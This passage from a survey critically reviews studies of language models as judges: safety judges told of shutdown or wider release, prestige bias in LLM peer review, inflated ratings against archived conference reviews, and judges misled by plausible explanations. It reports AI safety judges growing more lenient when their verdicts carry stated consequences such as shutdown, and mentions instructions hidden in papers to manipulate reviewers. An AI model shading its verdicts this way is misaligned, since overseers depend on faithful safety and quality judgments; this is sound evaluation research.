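| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

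The message about wider release produced the largest drop on these two benchmarks, 9.8 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that stated consequences consistently make judges more lenient, and report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across HarmBench and WildGuard. Their detailed results support this conclusion much better for HarmBench than for WildGuard. Averaged over all judges, messages and types of response, the share of responses called unsafe fell by 2.7 points on HarmBench, with drops in 30 of 36 combinations and rises in 3. The average drop on WildGuard was 0.5 points, and the share fell in 16 combinations and rose in 13.

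Some of the drop was on safe responses that the judge had wrongly flagged, so a lower share isn't always a worse result. On HarmBench's openly harmful responses, where leniency is clearly an error, the average drop was 2.2 points. On MT-Bench, the judges became stricter about refusals. DeepSeek-V3 called 55% of them unsafe when no consequence was stated and 66% when it was given the shutdown message.

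One might defend some leniency as a sensible response to the stakes. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, a judge that minimizes expected cost should call a response unsafe when

probability that it is unsafe > F / (F + M)

The threshold for flagging is 0.5 when false alarms and misses are equally bad. If a shutdown makes false alarms three times as bad as misses, the threshold rises to 0.75, so the judge should flag less. If release to millions of users makes misses three times as bad as false alarms, it falls to 0.25, so the judge should flag more. On HarmBench the judges flagged less in both cases, and the shutdown message had the smallest average effect of the three, so the judges don't seem to have been weighing how bad each kind of error would be.

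Any extra paragraph headed "important context" might have had a similar effect, and the experiment included no neutral message of the same length for comparison. It also had no second run without a message to show how many verdicts change between identical runs. The results show some leniency in three open-weight models on one benchmark, but they don't establish that mentioning consequences caused it.

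Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had noticed the consequences of its verdicts, and they report finding none. This is surprising because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which a judge could easily use when discussing a dangerous answer. The search may therefore have missed some text.

### Prestige and affiliation in LLM reviews

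In scientific reviewing, the most obvious source label is the author's institution. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. They gave each paper invented author names and an affiliation with one of four real universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, while Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, public universities in the same states, represented low prestige.

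With 40 names, 4 universities, 10 papers and 50 repetitions, each of five prompts produced 80,000 responses. Another 500 per prompt had no author details. The low-prestige universities had the following effects:

- The editor's quality score fell by 1.0%, or about 0.8 points for a paper that would otherwise get 80 out of 100.
- The reviewer's quality score fell by 0.6%.
- The reviewer recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, from an overall rate of 6.7%.
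- The editor's rate of immediate rejection did not clearly change.

The drop in the editor's score held in the physical, biological and social sciences after correction for the number of tests. The effect on recommended rejections was only just significant before any correction. Differences in quality scores by gender and race were 0.3% or less. One larger effect, which combined gender and university prestige, survived correction. The gap in recommended rejections between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones.

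Howell and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that revealing any author identity cut recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. This comparison depends on the 500 responses without author details, of which 8.2% recommended rejection. Sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 11%, which includes the overall rate of 6.7%. The prestige comparison uses far more responses, but they cover only ten papers, all good enough for *PNAS*. Affiliation might matter more for borderline papers.

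*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of affiliation on models' ratings. Five open models guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 published papers came from. Each model saw three versions of every paper, with no affiliation, a lower-ranked one or a higher-ranked one. The table shows how many papers each model placed in the top two quarters.

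| LLM reviewer | No affiliation | Lower-ranked | Higher-ranked | P value for any association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 185 | 187 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 163 | 167 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 24 | 27 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 76 | 82 | 84 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 61 | 71 | 0.054 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the models showed affiliation bias. Their data rule out a large effect but not a small one. All five models placed slightly more papers in the top half when the papers carried the higher-ranked affiliation than when they carried the lower-ranked one. Across the five models, the totals were 536 and 515 out of 1,000. That 2.1-point gap could be due to chance, but it is close to the 1.7-point difference in acceptance that they cite from an earlier test of GPT-3.5 on abstracts.

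The design was also not very sensitive. The statistical test treated the three versions of a paper as unrelated, which discards the main advantage of using the same paper three times. The models rarely chose the top or bottom quarter, and they guessed the right quarter only 25% to 35% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%. The ranking used to choose the affiliations placed the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known medical research centre, at the bottom, so the contrast was milder than Harvard against Bridgewater State.

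A coarse scale can hide a small preference, as with whole-number scores. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM reviewers favoured authors from highly ranked institutions, and that biases were stronger in ratings calculated from the models' token probabilities than in the ratings they wrote out. This fits the small but detectable effect on Howell and colleagues' 100-point scale and the null result with four categories.

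### When the source is evidence

Howell and colleagues call the prestige effect a bias because the texts were identical, so the affiliation held no information about the paper. That is true of the experiment, but the model didn't know that the affiliations were random. Outside an experiment, a source can be informative about things that a reader cannot check, such as whether the authors ran the study as they describe. If r is the quality a judge reads from the text, m is the average quality of work from that source, and k is the reliability of the reading, the most accurate estimate is

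k × r + (1 − k) × m

Suppose a judge gives its own reading of a paper a weight k of 0.8 and gives the average for the paper's source the remaining 0.2. It reads two identical papers as a 6, but one comes from a source whose work averages 6 and the other from a source whose work averages 5. Its estimates are then 6.0 and 5.8. If the judge could read quality perfectly, k would be 1 and the source would make no difference.

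A judge should therefore use the source when it must estimate something the text doesn't settle, such as whether to trust an unsupported medical claim. It should ignore the source when its instructions limit it to the text, as a rubric for clarity or coherence does, or when the review is double-blind. Double-blind review gives up some possible accuracy so that identical papers get identical treatment. If an editor or hiring committee will later consider the author's reputation separately, using the source also counts it twice, as with a prior score.

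Even where the source is fair evidence, a model's estimate of m may be wrong. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure far more often to people at prestigious universities, although in the United States tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with 41% and 54% nationally.

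Removing the names does not always make the review blind. Before Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini identified the real authors of six of the ten papers, which had circulated earlier as preprints or in the press.

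## Comparisons of model ratings with archived human reviews

Researchers can use archived conference reviews to check whether a judge's scores were too high to begin with, which the experiments described so far don't show. They download papers from OpenReview, the public platform that hosts ICLR's reviews, have a model rate each paper on the conference's scale, and subtract the average human rating from the model's. They can also check whether the model rates accepted papers above rejected ones.

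Comparing model ratings with archived human reviews is cheap and covers real papers of every quality. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, paid about $300 for 900 reviews. But the human ratings are noisy, the model may be given a later version of the paper than the reviewers read, and its training data may have included the reviews. In several of these studies, researchers also hid instructions in the papers to manipulate the model, but all the figures below come from papers without such instructions.

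### GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. They sampled the ICLR papers by decision: 500 rejected papers, 300 posters (the ordinary form of acceptance), 100 papers marked as top 25%, and all 91 marked as top 5%. They prompted the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each rating, chosen because all of its reviewers had given that rating.

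GPT-5-mini's average rating was 6.86, which is 1.16 points higher than the human reviewers' average of 5.70. The gap was much larger for papers that the humans rated low. ICLR papers with a human average of about 3.5 got 2.48 points more from the model, while those with an average of about 7.5 got 0.34 points less. The model also used little of the scale. It gave half of the ICLR papers an 8, 32% a 6, 15% a 5 and 3% a 3, and it never gave a 1 or a 10.

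The average gap depends on which papers are in the sample, because the gap varies with the human rating. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, a table of conference statistics, puts the average human rating at ICLR 2023 at 4.63 for rejected papers and 6.59 for accepted ones. Linear interpolation between the two gaps above gives a gap of +1.7 points for the average rejected paper and +0.3 for the average accepted one. The same model would therefore seem to inflate ratings by about 1.3 points in a sample with 30% accepted papers and by about 0.6 in one with 75%.

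Another problem with the NeurIPS archive is that only 154 of the 2,824 papers that Zhu and colleagues collected from it were rejections. Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that in 2021, NeurIPS published the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors opted in. If the same rule applied in 2022, the rejected papers in the archive are a self-selected group.

### How many rejected papers would have passed

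Zhu and colleagues also asked what would happen if GPT-5-mini's ratings decided acceptance. For each type of acceptance, they found the average human rating exceeded by at least 95% of the papers, which was 5.0 for posters. GPT-5-mini rated 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers at 5.0 or higher, so they concluded that 95.8% of them would have counted as acceptable.

This overstates the problem, because a 5 on the ICLR 2023 scale means just below the acceptance threshold, which is a recommendation to reject. About 150 of the 991 ICLR papers got a 5. Even if all of these were rejected papers, about 330 other rejected papers got a 6 or an 8. GPT-5-mini would therefore have accepted between two thirds and 96% of the rejected papers, and probably closer to two thirds, since most of the fives presumably went to weak papers.

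The comparison should also apply the same cut-off to the human ratings. Zhu and colleagues chose 5.0 so that nearly all posters would pass, but many rejected papers also pass a cut-off that low. Paper Copilot gives a standard deviation of 0.96 for the human averages of rejected papers. If these averages roughly follow a normal distribution, about 35% of them were also 5.0 or higher.

A cut-off of 6, the lowest rating that recommends acceptance, is a fairer test. About 8% of rejected papers had a human average of 6 or higher, while GPT-5-mini gave at least two thirds of them a 6 or higher. Single ratings vary more than averages, so one human reviewer would recommend accepting more than 8%. But according to figures from Arbuzov and colleagues, only about a third of all first-round ratings at ICLR 2023 were 6 or higher, and that includes the ratings of accepted papers. GPT-5-mini was clearly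 too lenient, but 95.8% is the wrong measure of its leniency.

### Regression to the mean

Even a perfect judge would seem to inflate the ratings of papers that humans rated low. A paper can get a low average because it is weak or because it drew harsh reviewers, and the papers with the lowest averages are more likely than others to have drawn harsh reviewers. New, unbiased ratings of these papers will therefore be higher on average, an effect known as regression to the mean.

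To see how large the effect is, let T be a paper's quality on the rating scale and H its average human rating, which differs from T by a random error e that is independent of T and averages zero:

H = T + e

The reliability r is the share of the variance in H that comes from quality:

r = Var(T) / Var(H) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

The best straight-line prediction of T from H has a slope of Cov(T, H) / Var(H). Because e is independent of T, Cov(T, H) equals Var(T), so the slope is r. The line passes through the mean m, which T and H share. The expected quality of a paper with human average H is therefore

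E[T | H] = m + r(H − m)

This is exact if T and e are normally distributed, and otherwise it is the best linear approximation. A judge that reported T without any error would show an average gap of

E[T | H] − H = (1 − r)(m − H)

With a mean rating of 5.5 and an assumed reliability of 0.5, a paper with a human average of 3.5 has an expected quality of 5.5 + 0.5 × (3.5 − 5.5) = 4.5, so even a perfect judge would seem to inflate its rating by 1.0. The table compares this with GPT-5-mini's results.

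| Human average | Expected quality | Gap for a perfect judge | Gap for GPT-5-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | +2.48 | +1.48 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 | −0.34 | +0.66 |

Noise therefore explains about 40% of the gap on the weak papers. On the same assumptions, a perfect judge would have rated the strong papers a full point lower than the humans did, since some of them had lucky reviews. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini as better calibrated on strong papers because its ratings there were close to the human ones. Compared with the perfect judge, however, it inflated the ratings of both groups, and those of the weak papers about twice as much.

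GPT-5-mini's ratings also rose less with the human ratings than noise alone would explain. As the human average rose from 3.5 to 7.5, the model's average rose from 5.98 to 7.16, or about 0.3 points per human point. Because of the noise, even a perfect judge's average would rise by only 0.5 points per human point.

Noise can't explain the overall gap of 1.16 points, because it averages out over a whole pool of submissions. Zhu and colleagues also sampled a larger share of accepted papers than a typical pool contains. Human ratings of accepted papers tend to be too high, so a perfect judge would have rated this sample slightly lower than the human reviewers did.

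### Measured reliability of human ratings

The assumed reliability of 0.5 is close to what conferences have measured. If two independent panels rate the same papers, the correlation between the panels' average ratings equals r. NeurIPS has run this experiment twice. The correlation was 0.55 in 2014, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues found 0.575 before the reviewers' discussion and 0.586 after it.

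ICLR has not reviewed papers twice, but Arbuzov and colleagues took papers with four reviews and correlated the average of two reviews with the average of the other two. In first-round ratings, the result was 0.388 for 2023 and 0.312 for 2025. An average of four reviews is more reliable than an average of two, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the difference:

reliability of four reviews = 2 × (reliability of two) / (1 + reliability of two)

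This is 0.56 for 2023 and 0.48 for 2025. With reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.59, a perfect judge would appear to inflate a score of 3.5 by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Using a mean of 5.13, the average for all ICLR 2023 submissions in Paper Copilot's table, lowers the apparent inflation for 2023 to 0.7 points. This leaves about 1.5 points or more of GPT-5-mini's gap on these papers unexplained.

Final ratings agree more than first-round ones, but they may not be more reliable. Among ICLR 2025 papers that stayed in the process, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards. A correlation of 0.33 implies a reliability of 0.66 for the average of four reviews, but by then the reviewers could read each other's comments, so their errors were no longer independent. The two NeurIPS committees worked separately, and discussion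 hardly brought their averages closer together. A reliability of 0.66 would in any case leave more of GPT-5-mini's gap unexplained.

Reliability also varies between reviewers. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that the correlation between two ICLR 2023 reviewers rose with their stated confidence, from 0.24 at level 2 to 0.49 at level 5, the highest level, which only 10% of reviewers chose. A single correction for noise is therefore too small for some papers and too large for others.

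A better design is to sort papers by one human review and measure the gap between the model's ratings and those in the other reviews. The errors in those other reviews do not affect the sorting, so no correction is needed.

### Differences between model families and generations

Other models rate very differently from GPT-5-mini. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same instructions and 898 papers, about 300 each from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers higher than the human reviewers did, by an average of 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 rated papers lower than the human reviewers did on both ICLR sets, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower on all three sets. The table shows how often ten of the models gave a rating of 8 or higher, which on the ICLR scale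 means a clear accept.

| Model | Version from | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 57% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 21% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 47% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 74% | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 72% | 86% | 52% |
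| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 94% | 91% | 71% |

OpenAI's models became much stricter between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4. Google's models hardly changed in the eleven months between the two versions shown, and Qwen3.5-9B, released in the same month as GPT-5.4, was almost as generous as Llama-3.3-70B. So a model's family mattered more than its release date, at least among these models, most of which are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families.

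The rating scale also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 47% of ICLR 2023 papers an 8 or higher, but almost no NeurIPS papers. NeurIPS used every whole number from 1 to 10, while ICLR's scale had no rating between 6 and 8. A paper that would get a 7 on the NeurIPS scale has to be rounded up or down on ICLR's, which may explain much of the difference.

GPT-5.4's ratings may be less harsh than they look. Li and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 sample across orals (papers chosen for a talk), spotlights, posters and rejections, so about three quarters of the papers had been accepted. If the sample's average human rating was one point above the average for all submissions, an unbiased judge whose ratings correlated with the human ratings at r = 0.5 would also rate these papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

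In many archives, the model reads a different text from the one the reviewers read, because authors revise their papers in response to reviews and OpenReview usually keeps the revised version. A model may therefore be right to rate a paper more highly than the reviewers did. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, avoided this problem by collecting 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers before the revisions appeared. The human reviewers' ratings averaged 4.3, GPT-5's averaged 6.8, and those of Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B both averaged 7.9. Because the models rated the original manuscripts, revisions can't explain this inflation of 2.5 to 3.6 points.

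The largest claim of inflation comes from *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), which tested nine open-weight models on tens of thousands of papers from OpenReview and reports that they inflate ratings by 3 to 5 points. The paper's own error figures show that this can't be the average over all papers. When the models read the full text, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 3.4 for Llama-3.3-70B. Each model's average inflation can't be larger than its mean absolute error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average but not in the mean absolute error.

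A gap of 3 to 5 points or more does fit the weakest papers. The models' mean absolute error was about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated 3 or lower, compared with 0.55 to 1.02 on papers that humans rated 7 or higher. Regression to the mean also contributes to this contrast, but with the same mean and reliability as before, it would produce a gap of 1.75 points on a paper that humans rated 2, much less than the error Akella and colleagues found.

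Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues got the opposite result in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (December 2025), which used 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, half accepted and half rejected. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Reviewer | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.70 (1.33) | 5.42 (0.97) |
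| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 (0.83) | 5.50 (0.83) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 (0.87) | 4.87 (1.17) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 (1.11) | 4.88 (1.01) |

Humans gave higher ratings than the models in five of the six comparisons, probably because of the prompt. It instructed the models to act as rigorous reviewers for a top conference, to accept papers at a rate in line with the conference's own, and to reject any paper that was unsound, badly presented or not original enough.

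The same model can give very different ratings in different studies. GPT-4o mini never gave more than a 7 in the study by Bonifazi and colleagues, but it gave 72% of NeurIPS papers an 8 or higher in the 12-model benchmark. GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to half of the ICLR 2023 papers in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but to only about a fifth in the benchmark. The samples differed, but Zhu and colleagues also saw large shifts when they changed the prompt and kept the same papers. An inflation figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and scale, and it would be a mistake to use it to correct ratings from another set-up.

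### Separating accepted papers from rejected ones

A conference could correct for constant inflation by raising its cut-off, but only if the model ranks papers well, and some of the models that give inflated ratings don't. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03. Qwen3-VL-235B's averages for the two groups differed by only 0.09 points, and neither model's ratings correlated clearly with the human ones.

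GPT-5, by contrast, ranked these 50 papers well, although its ratings were 2.5 points too high on average. They correlated with the human averages at 0.62. Noise in the human averages would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of √r, where r is their reliability, or about 0.71 if r is 0.5. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for GPT-5's correlation is wide, roughly 0.41 to 0.77.

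Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested three stronger models on ICLR 2026 papers. They matched all 224 orals with posters and rejected papers on similar topics, then took 100 papers of each kind from the matched groups. The models received ICLR's reviewing instructions and its 2026 rating scale, which uses only even numbers. The table gives median ratings.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
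|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings did not differ significantly from the human reviewers' ratings on rejected papers or posters. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated rejected papers, posters and orals higher than the humans did, and gave 16 rejected papers an 8. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but only the human ratings separated orals from posters.

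The researchers compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Dividing U by the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper gives the AUC. The published values fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, not the stated 200 and 100, so the tests may have covered half of the sample. If so, the AUC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for the human reviewers. The same calculation for the older models in the study by Bonifazi and colleagues gives an average of 0.60, compared with 0.87 for humans.

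These comparisons favour the human reviewers, because area chairs used the human ratings to make the decisions. It would be fairer to compare the model with a second human panel that had no influence on the outcome. Suppose a conference accepts the top 30% of papers by one panel's average, and a second panel's average correlates with the first at 0.58, as at NeurIPS. If both averages are normally distributed, the second panel's AUC is about 0.78, almost the same as GPT-5.4's. The models also had some advantages. Half of the accepted papers were orals, which should be easier to tell from rejected papers. Some of the PDFs also showed the decision until the researchers removed it, so the models evidently read versions from after the review process.

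Human committees also disagree about which papers should be orals, which makes the failure to pick them out less damning. At NeurIPS 2021, one committee chose four of the duplicated papers as orals and the other chose two, and each committee accepted the other's orals only as posters. Counting orals and spotlights together, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees chose 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. A second group of human experts might therefore not have separated ICLR's orals from its posters very well either.

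The lower ratings for orals also don't prove that GPT-5.4 and Claude were too harsh on the best work. If all ICLR 2026 submissions averaged 4.3, as in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, and the reliability was 0.5, a paper with a human average of 6.5 has an expected quality of 5.4. The two models' median of 6 is above that.

Systems built specially for reviewing did not separate accepted from rejected papers any better. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) ran five such systems, published in 2024 and 2025, on 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. Only the human scores differed between the two groups. Yet some of the systems found more of the papers' critical flaws than the human reviewers did, so finding flaws evidently doesn't guarantee a rating that reflects them.

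### Published reviews in the training data

ICLR's reviews and decisions are public, so a model may have been trained on them and may recall the reviewers' judgments instead of assessing the papers itself. Developers might even train on them deliberately. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset* (2025) recommends the archive as material for post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text.

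Zhu and colleagues began their prompt by asking GPT-5-mini whether it had seen the paper or its reviews before, and discarded the model's review if the answer was yes. This is a weak safeguard, because a model can't reliably report what was in its training data. A verdict in that data may influence the model's review even if the model can't identify the source.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the leniency, however. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, found that models accepted many unsound proposals derived from ICLR submissions. It argues that a model that had memorized the reviewers' verdicts would have identified the weak proposals more easily, so the true leniency may be even greater. This is plausible, but a model's training data might also include a rejected paper's later publication elsewhere, or papers that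 cite it approvingly, and the model might rate it higher as a result.

The worry is greater for a model that appears to rank papers well, because remembering the decisions would produce the same result. *NovBench* (2026), which tests how well models assess a paper's novelty, found similar performance across publication years and concluded that memorization did not explain this performance. Llama-3.3-70B allows a rough check of whether memorization affects the inflation. It came out in December 2024, weeks after the ICLR 2025 reviews became public, so it is unlikely to have trained on them. Its ratings for that year were 1.81 points too high, compared with 1.50 for ICLR 2023, whose reviews had been public for two years. The difference is in the direction that *SoundnessBench* predicts, but it is small, and the two samples may have differed in quality.

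The more reliable remedy is to use papers newer than the model. *SoundnessBench* separately analyzes ICLR 2026 submissions, using only models whose documented training data ends before September 2025, and describes this as reducing the risk without eliminating it. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues chose their three conferences for the same reason. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez selected models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission period and switched off web search. If the developers' stated dates are right, those models could have seen early drafts of some papers but not their reviews, so GPT-5.4's AUC of 0.79 can't come from remembering the reviews.

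## Tests on work whose faults are known

When a judge's rating differs from a human's, either could be wrong, because human ratings are noisy and partly a matter of taste. Testers can avoid this problem by using work they know is faulty. If a comment tells a student to rename a variable that doesn't exist in the student's program, the comment is wrong whether or not anyone likes its style, and a judge that approves it has made a mistake. Testers can measure the share of good work the judge accepts (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the share of bad work it rejects (the true negative rate, or TNR).

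Researchers get work with known faults by having experts check it against the facts or by planting errors in sound work. Experts still have to use some judgment and can disagree about borderline cases. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

### Judges of programming feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on every program, then judged all fourteen models' feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. The researchers prompted each judge to find the student's mistakes itself before assessing the comments. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, counting a comment as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

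Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all fourteen judges.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem because only about 7.6% of the comments were invalid. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right about 91% of the time on these comments, while a judge that accepted every comment would be right 92% of the time.

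The prompt said that a teaching assistant had written the feedback. How an author is described can shift verdicts, so this description may have made the judges more trusting and may explain some of their leniency. About 10% of the judgments had no usable label, mostly because the judge did not follow the required format.

### How missed errors inflate the pass rate

Let p be the share of the work that is good and q the share that the judge passes. The judge passes good work at the rate TPR and bad work at the rate 1 − TNR, so

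q = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)

Suppose that 60% of the work is good and the judge has rates of 0.96 and 0.25. Then

q = 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.576 + 0.300 = 0.876

The judge passes 87.6% of the work, although only 60% deserves to pass. It is also a poor filter, since 66% of the work it passes is good, only six percentage points more than in the full set.

Rearranging the formula shows that the same judge also compresses differences:

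q = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × p = 0.75 + 0.21p

Each extra percentage point of good work raises the pass rate by only 0.21 points. If 60% of one model's output is good and 80% of another's is, the judge passes 87.6% of the first model's output and 91.8% of the second's, so a 20-point difference shrinks to about 4. A developer choosing between the two models could easily mistake that gap for noise.

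The table compares this judge with one that has Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates.

| Share of work that is good | Pass rate with TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25 | Pass rate with TPR 0.838, TNR 0.535 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83.4% | 61.4% |
| 60% | 87.6% | 68.9% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 81.0% |

The pass rate can also be too low. When nearly all the work is good, there is little bad work to pass by mistake, so wrongful rejections can outnumber wrongful passes. The lenient judge inflates the pass rate whenever less than 95% of the work is good, but the judge with Gemini's rates does so only when less than 74% is good. This may explain why the largest error by any single judge in the study was an underestimate. That judge put the share of valid comments from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the experts put it at 92.8%.

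An operator who knows both of a judge's rates can correct the average by solving the formula for p, but this doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

### Leniency and the ability to tell good from bad

A judge may pass bad work because it can't tell it from good work, or because it accepts anything that isn't plainly wrong. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of each piece of work, which we can treat as a number, and accepts the work if that number is above a threshold k. For bad work, the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For good work, they follow a normal distribution with mean d′ and the same standard deviation. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

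TNR = Φ(k)

TPR = Φ(d′ − k)

Let z be the inverse of Φ. Solving for d′ gives the discriminability, which measures how far apart good and bad work look to the judge:

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

The criterion c is the distance between the judge's threshold and the neutral one, halfway between the two means:

c = k − d′/2 = [z(TNR) − z(TPR)] / 2

A negative c means that the judge is lenient. With rates of 0.96 and 0.25,

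d′ = 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08

c = (−0.67 − 1.75) / 2 = −1.21

The judge can tell good work from bad to some extent, but its threshold is far too low. With a neutral threshold, it would classify about 70% of each kind correctly (Φ(1.08/2)).

A stricter threshold would bring the pass rate much closer to the truth but barely improve the accuracy of individual verdicts. It would raise the true negative rate from 25% to 70% but lower the true positive rate from 96% to 70%. If 60% of the work is good, the pass rate would fall from 87.6% to 54%. The share of correct verdicts would rise only from 68% to 70%, because the judge would wrongly reject much more good work.

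Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45. It was less lenient than a judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25, but measured by d′ it was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

These figures depend on the assumption that both distributions are normal with equal variance. If the judge's impressions of good work had half the spread of its impressions of bad work, the same two rates would imply that it could get 55% of each kind right at the threshold where its error rates are equal. With one and a half times the spread, it could get 78% right. Testers can't check the assumption if the judge only answers "valid" or "invalid", because that gives them a single pair of rates. With scores on a scale, they could try several thresholds.

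### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, so a judge often receives an argument for the answer it is checking. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such arguments affect 14 judges that read both images and text. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

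GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and several kinds of explanation for each: plain justifications, step-by-step reasoning, and explanations using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives the rates for seven of the judges with no explanation and with a plain justification.

| Judge | TNR, no explanation | TNR, plain justification | TPR, no explanation | TPR, plain justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
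| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 79.3% | 95.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 81.0% | 95.2% |
| Mean of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 76.7% | 87.4% |

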